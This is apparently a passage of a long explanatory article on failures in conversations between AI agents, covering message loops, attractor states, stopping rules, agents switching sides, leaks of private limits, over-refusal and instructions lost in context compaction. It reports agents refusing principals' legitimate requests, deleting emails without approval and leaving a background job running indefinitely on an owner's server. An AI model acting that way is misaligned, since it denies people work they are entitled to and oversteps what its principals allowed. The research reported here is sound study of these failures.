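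With Claude as the professor's agent, the average fell to 19 messages, and nine of the ten runs succeeded. In the reply model, an average of 162 messages corresponds to two agents that each answer about 99.4% of the messages they receive. If one of them answered only 90%, the average would drop to about 18, which may explain why changing one agent had such a large effect. The model's figure is close to the observed 19 partly by luck, because the real counts also include the messages that arranged the meeting, and the runs varied widely.

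Success fell as more students joined, but for a different reason. The professor's agent usually gave out slots in the order that requests arrived and then turned later students away, when it could have moved an earlier booking to fit everyone in. With five students, each set of models succeeded in 60% of runs. Oddly, the all-GPT runs averaged more messages with three students (255) than with seven (205). A time limit or some other cutoff may have ended runs early, so the loops could otherwise have gone on for longer.

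Livelocks appeared in the staff meeting. The researchers tried three ways of passing messages, with these results for five assistants:

| How the agents communicated | Success, all GPT-5.4 | Success, with Claude | Messages, all GPT-5.4 | Messages, with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages, a separate context for each counterpart | 30% | 0% | 242 | 126 |
| Private messages, one context for all of an agent's conversations | 50% | 90% | 237 | 204 |
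| A group chat | 60% | 80% | 10 | 46 |

With separate contexts, every run that included Claude failed when there was more than one assistant. Claude usually began, sensibly, by asking everyone when they were free, but the replies arrived in separate contexts, so it couldn't combine them. Some runs became livelocks, in which the agents kept writing without settling on a time. Others ended in split bookings, a form of false agreement in which different assistants had different times for the same meeting.

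GPT-5.4 more often proposed a time at the start. If the time suited everyone, each assistant's agent could record it, and nobody had to combine answers. If one assistant was busy, the agents often failed to find another time. GPT-5.4's cruder plan needed less memory, so its higher score in this condition doesn't show that it was better at scheduling.

When each agent kept all its conversations in one context, the success rate with Claude rose from 0% to 90% for seven assistants. The models and calendars had not changed, so the harness had been causing the livelock. With five assistants, the number of messages also rose from 126 to 204 even though the agents now nearly always got a result, so a high message count is a poor sign of failure.

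The shared context had drawbacks in the one-to-one scenario. Some students' agents changed an existing meeting with an adviser because they mistook it for the one with Alvarez. The professor's unnecessary updates to other students also led to more acknowledgments.

The group chat delivered every message to all the agents in the same order. This cut traffic by a factor of 20 to 25 in the all-GPT runs, partly because the professor's agent no longer had to write a similar message to each assistant. But agents could still write at the same time. Chugh and colleagues illustrate the problem with three agents. Alice proposes Tuesday. Bob accepts, but Cara asks for Wednesday. Bob switches to Wednesday to suit Cara while Alice is still answering his acceptance. Alice then announces Wednesday just as Cara gives way and agrees to Tuesday. They still have no agreed date, even though each agent tried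 to accommodate the others. In one real run, the professor's agent kept asking for times that an assistant had already sent.

The number of messages rose as groups grew, but less sharply than the researchers suggest when they warn that replying to everything leads to an explosion of messages. The all-GPT chats averaged 7, 10 and 13 messages with three, five and seven assistants, so the number of messages only kept pace with the size of the group. Runs with Claude went from 15 messages to 46 and then 56. It isn't clear why agents that thanked each other for a hundred messages in private were so brief in a group. Perhaps no particular agent is expected to reply to a message sent to everyone.

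### Talking with nothing left to do

After two agents complete a booking, they are still in contact but have no task left. Researchers have studied a similar situation by connecting two models without giving them a task.

Anthropic reported such an experiment in its 2025 system card for Claude 4, which describes its tests of those models. It had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, starting from prompts such as "You have complete freedom", and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The models nearly always began by discussing consciousness and their own nature. They then thanked each other profusely and, in most conversations, moved on to spiritual language, emojis or blank space. One transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a condition that a system tends towards and then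 stays in.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the pattern to a bias that is almost imperceptible in a single reply but grows when a model keeps building on its own output. The same thing could happen after two agents finish a restaurant booking, if each answers the other's thanks with slightly warmer thanks.

The topic depends on the model. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures. When the researchers asked for a conversation about climbing, two copies ended up repeating "Grades are local" to each other. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests on Claude models, reports that Haiku 4.5's most common topic was the conversation itself, in about half of its conversations.

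Prohibiting the habit had limited success. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a long list of things to avoid, including frameworks and decision trees, and told it to talk like a person. The conversation started normally, but by turn 22 the model was building a decision procedure again. Chugh and colleagues suggest that general guidelines on communication might reduce acknowledgment loops. This result gives some reason to doubt that, although "don't reply to thanks" is a much narrower instruction than a ban on a subject the model keeps returning to.

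We can't use these chats to estimate how often booking agents will loop, because the models had no task to complete and a fixed limit, rather than the models, usually ended the chats. But having a task doesn't fully prevent the drift. In Anthropic's automated tests, which gave Claude Opus 4 a specific task or role, about 13% of the interactions reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a debate about school uniforms in which Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini stopped arguing and began praising each other. Bargaining agents that did the same would waste messages and also stop negotiating for the people they represent.

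Models can sometimes break out of a loop. In another conversation in the same paper, about New Year's resolutions, a Claude Haiku model wrote that it needed to "gently interrupt this pattern". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 agreed that they had reached a natural end, exchanged several blank messages, and then remarked that this silent exchange was also a loop.

In the best-known case with working agents, a person kept the exchange going by prompting the agents every few messages to write more. Shapira and colleagues had thought that the two agents, Ash and Flux, were stuck in an endless exchange, and the agents' owner panicked and took Flux down. The researchers then produced a loop on purpose. They told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, which in effect guaranteed a reply. The agents talked for about an hour, then shut down the scheduled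 jobs that kept the exchange going.

During that hour the agents also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, though they had been asked only for a conversation. They did eventually stop, even under instructions that gave them no reason to, but Flux had set up a background job on the owner's server to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

The cost of even a harmless loop grows faster than its length. If a model reads the whole conversation before writing each message, a conversation of six messages involves reading 15 messages in total, counting repeats, and one of 162 messages involves reading 13,041. Harnesses can trim the context, and model providers may charge less for text they have already processed, but the principals still pay for a conversation that neither wanted.

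### How email programs stopped answering each other

Email had this problem long before language models. If two people both turn on automatic replies while on holiday, one notice can trigger the other, and the programs could keep exchanging them until one person returns. Moore's *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (RFC 3834, 2004) sets out the standard remedy and states that a program must not "blindly send a response for every message received".

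Under the standard, an automatic reply should carry a field called Auto-Submitted, and other programs should not automatically answer a message that has this field. A holiday notice sent in reply to a person's email should therefore not trigger another automatic reply. Moore also recommends that a program send the same absence notice to the same person no more than once in seven days, which limits the number of messages even when the other program ignores the field.

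The standard also covers the group case. Moore describes a "sorcerer's apprentice" mode, in which one message triggers several others and each of those triggers the same bug. To reduce the risk, an automatic response should generally go to only one recipient.

Programs can follow the rule only if they can recognise automatic mail. *How to detect automatically generated emails* (2018), written by a developer who had built a detector and scanned about 100,000 emails with it, reports that reliable detection is "not always easy".

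AI agents can't adopt the rule as it stands. Every message from Ana's agent is automatic, so a restaurant's agent that never answered automatic messages would never take her booking. Moore recognised that some addresses exist to give automatic answers, and his examples include a calendar service that accepts appointment requests by email. He also required programs that invite replies from other programs to prevent loops between them. Agents could keep the principle by marking messages that need no answer instead of messages that a machine wrote. A mark on "Your table is booked" could then stop the other harness from running its model just to say thank you.

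### Rules for stopping

Developers can also put a stopping rule in the harness, but every rule risks ending a conversation that somebody needed.

The simplest safeguard is a limit on turns. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports that common software for building agents can already cap turns, time, retries or spending. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for instance, raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. The paper argues that the limit must cover the path that keeps the loop going. When two agents act for different principals, that path runs through both harnesses. If Ana's harness restarts its count of her agent's steps after each incoming message, her agent could keep thanking the restaurant forever without reaching the limit. The harness has to count messages across the whole exchange.

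A limit of 100 messages would have shortened the loops between one student and one professor. It would also have interrupted nearly every staff meeting with five assistants in which Claude kept a single context, and nine out of ten of those meetings succeeded. Some might already have agreed on a time by message 100, but a message count doesn't show whether they had. A limit can also end a conversation at a bad moment, such as after Ana's agent has accepted a £15 deposit but before the restaurant has confirmed it. Limits also reward delay. Chugh and colleagues tested an agent that always replied promptly with another excuse for not meeting, and it often pushed the meeting beyond the requested week. Under a turn limit, such an agent would only have to keep making excuses until it reached the limit.

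A repetition check ends a conversation when its messages become too similar. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, connected two older models that had been trained only to continue text. In 35 of 50 conversations, the messages became repetitive within 25 turns. The researchers' software flagged a conversation when the distance between consecutive messages stayed below a cutoff for three steps in a row. Comparing the messages' meanings showed the repetition more clearly than comparing their words.

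Modern models often repeat themselves in new words. Two copies of OLMo, an open model, kept wishing each other calm harbours, kind tides and guiding stars in different phrasing. A reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* measured how much the conversation files could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses well. The file for Trinity Large, which often repeated itself word for word, shrank by a factor of 57, compared with about 12 for Claude Opus 4.5. A check for identical text would catch word-for-word loops but miss many of the reworded ones.

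A check that compares messages by meaning would catch more farewells, but it could also interrupt conversations that repeat things for good reason. When one agent reads back the terms of a contract and the other confirms them, their messages should match. Haggling over a deposit also produces similar messages. A safer check would compare the latest offer, the open questions and the records, and intervene only when none of them has changed for several messages.

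Instead of cutting off the conversation at that point, the harness can prompt the agents to summarise it. *RADAgent* (2026), a system for analysing genetic data, prompts its model to write a summary when the model repeats a command. This stopped 12 of 14 loops, and the other two ran to a fixed limit on calls. Each loop involved one agent repeating its own commands, so the result may not apply to conversations between two agents. Still, a summary would at least show Ana where the negotiation stood.

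An explicit option not to reply deals with acknowledgment loops more directly. When Anthropic let its pairs of Claude models end their conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually finished before the spiritual stage. Zhang's models also had exits in some runs and almost never used them, but he had deliberately made the exits unattractive. One carried a warning never to use it, another supposedly cost $10,000, and a third came with the claim that puppies would die. His result shows that the models respected the warnings, but it is little evidence of how they would use an exit without such deterrents.

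Some evidence suggests that models would use the option to end conversations sensibly. In a separate test, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 end conversations with 850 simulated users. It most often left conversations about harmful or sexual content and privacy violations, and was least likely to leave ordinary ones about coding, legal questions or explanations of concepts. The test simulated human users, though, and a model might more readily leave a conversation with another party's agent.

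An agent can wrongly decide that a message needs no answer. Ana's agent writes, "One guest has a nut allergy." The restaurant's agent treats this as information and doesn't reply, while Ana's agent waits to hear whether the kitchen can accommodate the allergy. The result is a deadlock instead of a loop, and Shekkizhar and colleagues found that current software can't tell a deadlock from a request still in progress. An agent that stops should therefore send a visible closing mark, which the other harness can record without running its model. If the allergy question is still open, Ana's harness can then detect that the other side closed the exchange without answering it.

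A third model could instead decide when the conversation ends. *SPASM* (2026), a system for generating simulated conversations, has a separate model decide from the last few messages whether the conversation should naturally end. If the latest message contains a worry or a new question, the conversation continues. This model would recognise a string of goodbyes however the agents worded them. But if the allergy came up fifteen messages earlier and nobody answered, that message wouldn't be among those the model is given, and a cheerful exchange about window seats would look like a good place to stop.

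For a booking like Ana's, a closing mark with a generous turn limit as a backup would probably prevent most of the waste. Neither would resolve a clarification loop, because the agents would stop without the fact they need. To get it, Ana's agent should ask her which nuts she means.

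## Agents that stop speaking for their own side

A long conversation also gives an agent more chances to lose track of whom it represents. Suppose the restaurant's agent says that parties of six pay a deposit of £20 a head. Ana's agent could ask for £10, but instead it writes, "Our deposit is £20 a head for parties of six, and we take it off the bill on the night. Shall I confirm that for you?" The restaurant's agent says yes. The booking is within Ana's limit and the two records match, but Ana's agent spoke for the restaurant about the deposit, so no one tried to lower it for her.

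Echoing occurs when an agent abandons its own role and takes on its counterpart's. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) named the failure in *Echoing* and counted how often it happened between customers' agents and sellers' agents. Their study is earlier than the one with the sealed containers and used different conversations.

### How echoing differs from giving in

Agents often have good reason to make concessions. If Ana's agent accepts £15 a head because she wants the table and will pay up to £20, the concession is reasonable, since the agent has weighed the offer against her interests.

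Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. Ana's agent would be sycophantic if it called £20 "very fair" without knowing what other restaurants charge. Capitulation means abandoning the principal's position under pressure. If the restaurant's agent writes "£25 or the table goes to someone else" and Ana's agent accepts, it has broken her limit but still speaks as her agent. A reader can spot echoing by covering up the sender's name and asking who could have written the message. If Ana's agent writes "our deposit", it is echoing, because only a restaurant would say that.

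An agent can echo the other side and still get a good deal. In one of the published car sales, the dealer's agent offered a Toyota for $35,500 and a backup camera for another $500. The buyer's agent replied like a salesman, saying it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer's agent called that a great deal and went to start the paperwork, so the buyer saved $1,000.

### The Salesforce experiments

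Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce gave each agent a role, private tools and a private score to maximise. In three domains, a customer's agent dealt with a seller's agent over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. In the fourth, a patient's agent consulted a doctor's. The researchers paired each of 22 versions of the customer's agent with each of three versions of the seller's, which made 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations. Some of the 22 were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. GPT-4o then judged whether either agent in each completed conversation had sent a message that belonged to the other's role.

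In the commercial domains, the rate of echoing ranged from about 5% to 70% depending on the model, and customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents.

| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing, lowest and highest domain | Average turn of the first echo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | 3 to 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 3 to 4 |

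Larger models did not always echo less. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters echoed in 11.5% of conversations, less than many larger models. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, slightly less than the 37.7% for those that didn't, and raising the reasoning effort from low to high made no difference. In one conversation, a supplier's agent told a buyer's agent running on o3 at high effort that the catalogue had no details on the lithium cells it wanted. The buyer's agent answered "Great news" and offered to supply 100,000 of them at $3.20 each, though nothing in the transcript shows that either side had any to sell.

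The researchers looked for echoing only in the 93.2% of runs that ended with the task complete, so a success score based on completion would again have missed every case they counted.

The harm that echoing does to the principal is harder to measure. In one hotel conversation, the customer's agent accepted late checkout for $20, then told the hotel "I've saved that offer for you" and asked whether it could help with anything else. Under the instructions published for that scenario, each dollar was worth one point to the customer and late checkout was worth three, so the agent lost 17 points. In another conversation, the customer's agent began welcoming the hotel's agent to the hotel, but it had already secured a room for $140, below the hotel's previous offer of $145, so the echo did no harm. Both conversations count equally in the echoing rates, and the study does not report how much worse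 the deals were when agents echoed.

The rates also depend on the judge. People who reviewed a sample agreed with GPT-4o 91.1% of the time. But when the researchers gave 100 conversations from each domain to four models, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0% of them and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%, with the other two in between. Shekkizhar and colleagues take this as a sign that their figures may be too low, but it could equally mean that the other judges wrongly flag more conversations. The judge's instructions told it to watch for an agent repeating its counterpart's exact language, which a careful agent also does when it reads back the terms of a booking.

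### Why an agent might change sides

The likely explanation has four steps:

1. Developers train chat models to write the assistant's half of a conversation and to help the user, who writes the other half.
2. When two agents talk, a harness usually puts the counterpart's messages where the user's would go. Ana's wishes are in the standing instructions at the top of the context, so the restaurant's agent now occupies the place of the person to be helped.
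3. The transcript grows while Ana's instructions stay the same length. Half of it shows how a restaurant talks, and models tend to continue the patterns in their context.
4. If Ana's agent slips once, its own message in the restaurant's voice joins the transcript, and this makes another slip more likely.

*SPASM*, the paper on generating simulated conversations, offers hypotheses that cover most of this account and reports an experiment on the labels that tell a model who wrote each message. One agent played a client with an everyday worry, and another agent responded. In the baseline condition, the client's model received an ordinary transcript with standard role labels. In the other condition, software relabelled every message as either the reading model's own or its partner's. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of the baseline conversations, depending on the pair of models, and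 in none of the relabelled ones.

This shows that the way a harness presents the history can cause echoing, at least in the three models tested (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus). It is probably not the only cause, because many agents in *Echoing* echoed even though, judging by the published code, each already saw its own earlier messages marked as its own. The *SPASM* experiment gives another reason to distrust model judges, since its judge flagged echoing in 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, where people saw none.

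The evidence that models mistake the counterpart for the user is more anecdotal. In one case, a customer's agent was about to confirm a hotel booking as if it were the hotel. It wrote in its reasoning that "the user wouldn't care about my utility score", although only the hotel's agent would read its next message. Shekkizhar and colleagues warn, however, that such reasoning often looks like a justification produced after the model had settled on its answer.

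The researchers also suspect that training contains far more examples of models serving customers than of models being customers. That would explain why customers' agents echoed more, but the comparison isn't fair. The researchers picked the sellers' models partly because they seldom echoed, while the customers' models included Gemini 2.5 Flash. The medical consultations also only partly fit the explanation. If models simply reverted to the role of helpful expert, patients' agents should start acting as doctors as readily as buyers' agents start acting as sellers. One patient's agent did tell its doctor that "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like". But most models echoed less in consultations, perhaps because it's so clear which party is the doctor.

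The claim that the transcript gradually comes to influence an agent more than its instructions do is still conjecture. Echoing became more likely as conversations went on, with the first echo at turn 7.6 on average. But most completed conversations ended before turn 10, so agents were also confirming deals at around turns 7 and 8. Confirming a booking is the hotel's job, and several of the published echoes are confirmations. The stage of the deal may therefore matter more than the length of the transcript. Testing long negotiations in which nobody confirms anything would help to separate the two effects.

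### Reminding an agent who it is

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether clearer instructions reduce echoing by trying three versions of the prompt. The shortest said only "You are a customer agent", which a model could easily misread as a job in customer service. The second described someone who needs a room and is comparing offers. The third added that the agent was "not responsible for the hotel's business success". Stronger wording reduced echoing in some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed between 64% and 73% with all three versions, so ambiguous wording can't be the main reason it echoed.

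Repeating the instruction during the conversation went badly. Every few turns, the software added a reminder of the agent's role to the end of the agent's own last message in the conversation history. The model then copied the reminders as if they were part of its normal style. One customer's agent told the hotel that "your reservation for Room 103 is confirmed", then added a heading about reasserting its identity and the line "You are a customer agent". This is a poor test of reminders in general, because the researchers put them where the model was likely to copy them. A reminder in the standing instructions, or just before the model writes, might do better.

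Structured responses worked best. The agent had to fill in a form with two fields, first a short description of its role and then its message, and the software passed on only the message. Echoing fell to about 9% across 24 configurations. The form may have helped because the model states whom it represents just before writing the message, though the study doesn't test this explanation. Comparing the 9% with the overall average overstates the improvement, because the researchers tried the form only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models. They left out Gemini 2.5, which echoed most, because it could not combine the form with tools.

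Both the form and the relabelling would be easy to add to Ana's agent, and neither needs the restaurant's cooperation. It isn't clear how much they would help a current model. The models in *Echoing* date from 2024 and 2025, and those in *SPASM* are of a similar generation, so neither study measures how often the agents on sale in December 2026 stop speaking for their own side.

### When both agents work for the same person

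Changing roles matters less if the two agents share a principal. In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) paired a designer, meant to suggest improvements, with a programmer, meant to write C code. They tried 12 pairs drawn from seven open models. Every pair got the same task, a mathematical game based on the Fibonacci numbers, and could exchange messages for up to 10,000 rounds.

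In two pairs, the designer and the programmer swapped roles. In four others, both agents did a bit of everything. One of those four pairs, made up of two copies of DeepSeek-R1, was the only pair to start with a correct program and keep it to the end. Two copies of Qwen3 kept to their roles and wrote code that always compiled, but they never produced the game. Basu and colleagues also use the word "echoing", but they mean repetition. The successful DeepSeek-R1 pair repeated itself for 7,655 rounds.

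This is a case study with one task and two runs per pair, so it can't establish how role changes affect the result. It does show why switching roles has different consequences in different conversations. If the designer writes the program, whoever wanted it still gets it, but if Ana's agent starts speaking for the restaurant, nobody represents Ana.

### Staying in role and still letting the principal down

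An agent can speak as Ana's representative throughout and still represent her badly. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on arranging meetings and buying products. They completed nearly all the tasks, but in purchases they typically settled close to the highest price their principal would pay. They had usually looked up the relevant information and made counteroffers, but this gained their principal almost nothing. Telling the agents to push for the best possible outcome helped GPT-5.4 most, raising its share of the available value by 12 percentage points in purchases and 21 in scheduling.

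Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, attribute weak bargaining to habits that make a good assistant, such as openness and eagerness to agree. They trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to negotiate. When buying, the model opened below its target price 3% of the time before training and 78% of the time afterwards. Averaged over six kinds of negotiation and scheduling, the trained model did about as well as GPT-5.2. This is good evidence that training can correct weak bargaining, but it may not prevent echoing, since a model can bargain hard for the wrong side.

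Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, offer the most detailed breakdown of disloyalty. They divide it into six kinds, which would look like this in Ana's booking:

| Kind | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Reveals something the principal wanted kept private | "She'll go up to £20 a head." |
| Capitulation | Gives up the principal's position under pressure | Accepts £25 after an ultimatum |
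| Posture | Hints that the principal is keen or in a hurry | "She has her heart set on your place." |
| Authoring | Puts the leak or the concession into a document | Mentions the £20 limit in the written request |
| Moderation | Reveals a third party's private information | Names the friend with the allergy and describes her hospital stay |
| Sanity | Refuses the principal's own reasonable request | Won't remind Ana what limit she set |

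Agents that reveal their side's private limits often also accept offers that violate them. In Li and Shi's example, a woman asks $15,000 for her car but will take no less than $12,000. Her agent reveals the $12,000 as soon as the buyer asks. When the buyer then offers $11,500, the agent agrees and adds that she's "pretty motivated".

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models against a scripted counterpart that took full advantage of anything it learned. One agent asked an internet provider for a $165 credit but mentioned that its client would accept $145, and she got $145. The models broke at least one duty to the principal in 48% of the agreements they reached, by going past a limit, acting without permission or giving away something private. Real counterparts often exploit what they learn less fully than Liu's script did, so a leak would usually do less harm.

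### Agents that refuse too much

Li and Shi included the sanity tests so that a model couldn't score well by refusing to tell anyone anything. Such an agent would never leak Ana's limit, but it would be useless to her. They ran 13 models on 36 scenarios, with and without extra instructions about loyalty. Software searched the transcripts for facts the agent should have withheld, and two models judged whether the principal was harmed.

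Nine models harmed their principal in at most 19.5% of runs. GLM-4.6 did so in 46%, GPT-5 mini in 53.6%, GPT-5 in 71.1% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75.3%. The last three hardly leaked at all, and nearly all their failures were refusals of legitimate requests. The 36 scenarios came from a set that deliberately included many sanity tests, which count against a model that refuses a lot, but the gap was even wider on 24 new scenarios with a more even mix. GPT-5 was also among the models least prone to echoing in the Salesforce experiments, so an agent that sticks firmly to its role may still not do what its principal asks.

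Li and Shi also wrote loyalty instructions, which tell the agent to treat the counterpart as a stranger whose urgency is a tactic, to decline without listing what it is withholding, and to keep its offers away from the principal's private limit. With these instructions, Qwen3-32B caused harm in 12% of runs, down from 25%, but the nine better models showed no consistent gain as a group, and the three that refused too much got worse. When Liu gave the same instructions to another model, Qwen3.5-9B, it committed fewer breaches but reached a deal in only 26% of cases, down from 59%. The share of cases in which it got the right outcome without any breach fell by seven percentage points. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate with companies on customers' behalf, so a test by someone else is useful.

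The instructions also led agents to sometimes treat their own principal as the suspicious stranger. Of 12 requests from the principal, such as help drafting her self-review, the agent refused nine. Li and Shi then added a line to each message identifying the reader as the principal or a third party, and refusals fell to three. Clearly labeling the participants helped, as it did in *SPASM*.

Li and Shi conclude that the trade-off is structural, so any method that reduces leaks will increase refusals, and vice versa. They tried prompts, further training of small models and reinforcement learning, and none did well on both. They also cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had trained the previous version to withstand hostile agents, and found that this contributed to dishonesty. Without that training, Opus 4.8 was more honest but easier to scam. But that trade-off is between honesty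 and resistance to scams, so it is weak evidence about refusals. Li and Shi's own label is also hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off, since by their account it cut refusals without bringing the leaks back. An agent that confuses Ana with the restaurant will make both mistakes, and telling it which is which could reduce both.

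## Facts and limits lost over a long exchange

An agent can speak for Ana throughout and still lose track of what she told it. The nut allergy and the £20 limit on the deposit can each go missing in four ways:

| What happens | The nut allergy | The £20 limit |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is dropped | Ana's agent asks for a table for six and never mentions the allergy | Her agent no longer has the limit in its context and accepts £25 |
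| The fact is altered | "Nut allergy" becomes "prefers no nuts" | "At most £20 a head" becomes "about £20 a head" |
| A later guess overrides the fact | Her agent assumes that the set menu is safe and orders it | Her agent assumes that Ana would pay the going rate, which is £25 |
| The fact never reaches the record | Both agents discuss the allergy, but the notes field in the diary stays empty | Her agent says it will pay no more than £20, then authorises a card payment with no cap |

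These failures need different remedies. A better memory would bring back a dropped fact, but it wouldn't fill in an empty notes field. It also wouldn't help much when an agent goes with a guess even though the correct fact is still in its context.

### Early guesses that later turns build on

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how models handle instructions that arrive bit by bit. They split the instructions for 600 tasks, such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A simulated user first asked how long before Jay would be ready for his snowball fight, then revealed at most one more piece per message. The researchers tested 15 models and ran each task ten times in each format, producing more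 than 200,000 conversations.

On average, the models did 39% worse than when they received the whole instruction at once. Models that got all the pieces together in one list kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording wasn't the main cause. The models mainly became less reliable. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled.

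The models in these conversations still had all the earlier messages in context. Laban and colleagues found that the models tended to propose a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer when the real details arrived. They also gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in the middle. Long replies made these failures worse because they contained more assumptions.

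In Ana's booking, the restaurant's agent receives the request in pieces. Suppose her agent first asks for a table for six, and the restaurant's agent proposes the set menu. If her agent mentions the nut allergy three messages later, the set menu is already part of the plan, and the restaurant's agent may add a note about nuts when it should have started again with a different menu.

In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem. Ana's agent should therefore put the date, the number of guests and the allergy in its opening message. It can't include the £20 limit, because the restaurant would then know how much to ask for, so the agent has to keep the limit in its own context.

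### Forgetting or misunderstanding?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the experiment on four of the tasks and found the same trouble in newer models. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7 when given the full instruction and 48.5 when given it in pieces. But they argue the cause is unclear intent. When a user adds a detail without comment, the model often takes the message as approval of whatever it has assumed so far. The simulated users made this worse because, unlike many real people, they never corrected a wrong assumption.

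Researchers tested whether forgetting was the problem by giving GPT-4o-mini three kinds of help. Without help, it scored 53.6. A plain summary raised the score to only 54.7, and a tool that stored and retrieved the user's facts raised it to only 56.5. Having a second model rewrite the whole conversation as one complete request raised it to 73.9, compared with 86.9 for the original instruction.

This is good evidence against simple forgetting. It is harder to accept Liu and colleagues' claim that larger models can't solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to work out what the user wants. By the last message the user has supplied every piece, and models do well when they get the same pieces in one list. One rule that Liu and colleagues' system produced for rewriting conversations was to ignore the assistant's replies, which fits Laban and colleagues' explanation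 that the model's early guesses cause the trouble.

A July 2026 retest, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), gives a better idea of how recent models do. It separated three things a user might do: add a detail, change a detail, or move to a related task, such as from finding a restaurant to booking it. On school maths problems, GPT-5.5 scored 99% with a single full instruction. Its score fell to 96% with two added details, 97% with two changed details, and 87.5% with two changes of task. With two of each, it scored 80.5%.

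On easy problems, current models cope well with details that arrive late. On difficult web searches, though, added details lowered GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 46%. Part of that drop may be noise, since there were only 100 questions and the model scored 57% when all three kinds of change occurred together. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 fell from 86% to 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 86% to 84%. Three models scored zero on those tasks, but at least some of the agents had used up their allowed tool calls.

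The researchers also asked GPT-5.1, after each message, what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two added details, but only 82% of the time after two changes of task. A booking involves several such changes, from finding a table to agreeing a deposit to paying it. The allergy and the limit have to carry over each time.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents to answer questions, and they too became less accurate when a question was spread over a conversation. But at least one model kept nearly all of its accuracy, so the problem doesn't seem inevitable.

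### When the context gets long

According to *Slipstream* (2026), models also become less accurate as their context grows, even when every relevant fact is still there, with reported drops of between 13.9% and 85%. A harness can shorten the context by replacing it with a summary written by a model. Developers call this compaction, and any fact left out of the summary is lost.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed how compaction can go wrong in *Lost in Context Compaction*, after a user reported that her OpenClaw agent had deleted her emails. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, when a scripted message told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the compaction summary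 had left out the instruction.

Across a wider set of tests, the summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were small or open, and the contexts were long. On one set of conversations, summaries of contexts a tenth as long kept about 90% of the instructions.

Stronger models do better, but they tend to lose the same sort of instruction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions that people had given to coding agents before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the descriptions of what to build, compared with 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include prohibitions. In Ana's case, "table for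 six on Friday" would probably survive, while "no more than £20 a head" would be more likely to be lost.

Losses also build up, because agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI write each new summary from the previous one. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each round can only discard more, and that the model must choose what to keep before it knows the next question. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, a programming task came with three rules against cheating. On average, about one was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, even though the model had been told to preserve constraints. Results varied by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out 2.7.

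A single dinner booking is far too short to fill a modern model's context window. The risk of losing Ana's limit is greater for an agent that runs for days and handles her email and calendar in the same session. Where she states the limit also matters. In Salle and colleagues' setup, the harness restored the standing instructions after every compaction, but a rule in the user's first message remained in context only if the summary repeated it.

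### Passing facts along a chain

In a game of telephone, each player hears only the previous player's version. Suppose each fact survives each hand-off with probability p, independently of the other hand-offs and the other facts. Then one fact survives n hand-offs with probability pⁿ, and k facts all survive with probability pⁿᵏ. With p = 0.98, one fact survives 30 hand-offs with probability 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55, and five facts all survive with probability 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05.

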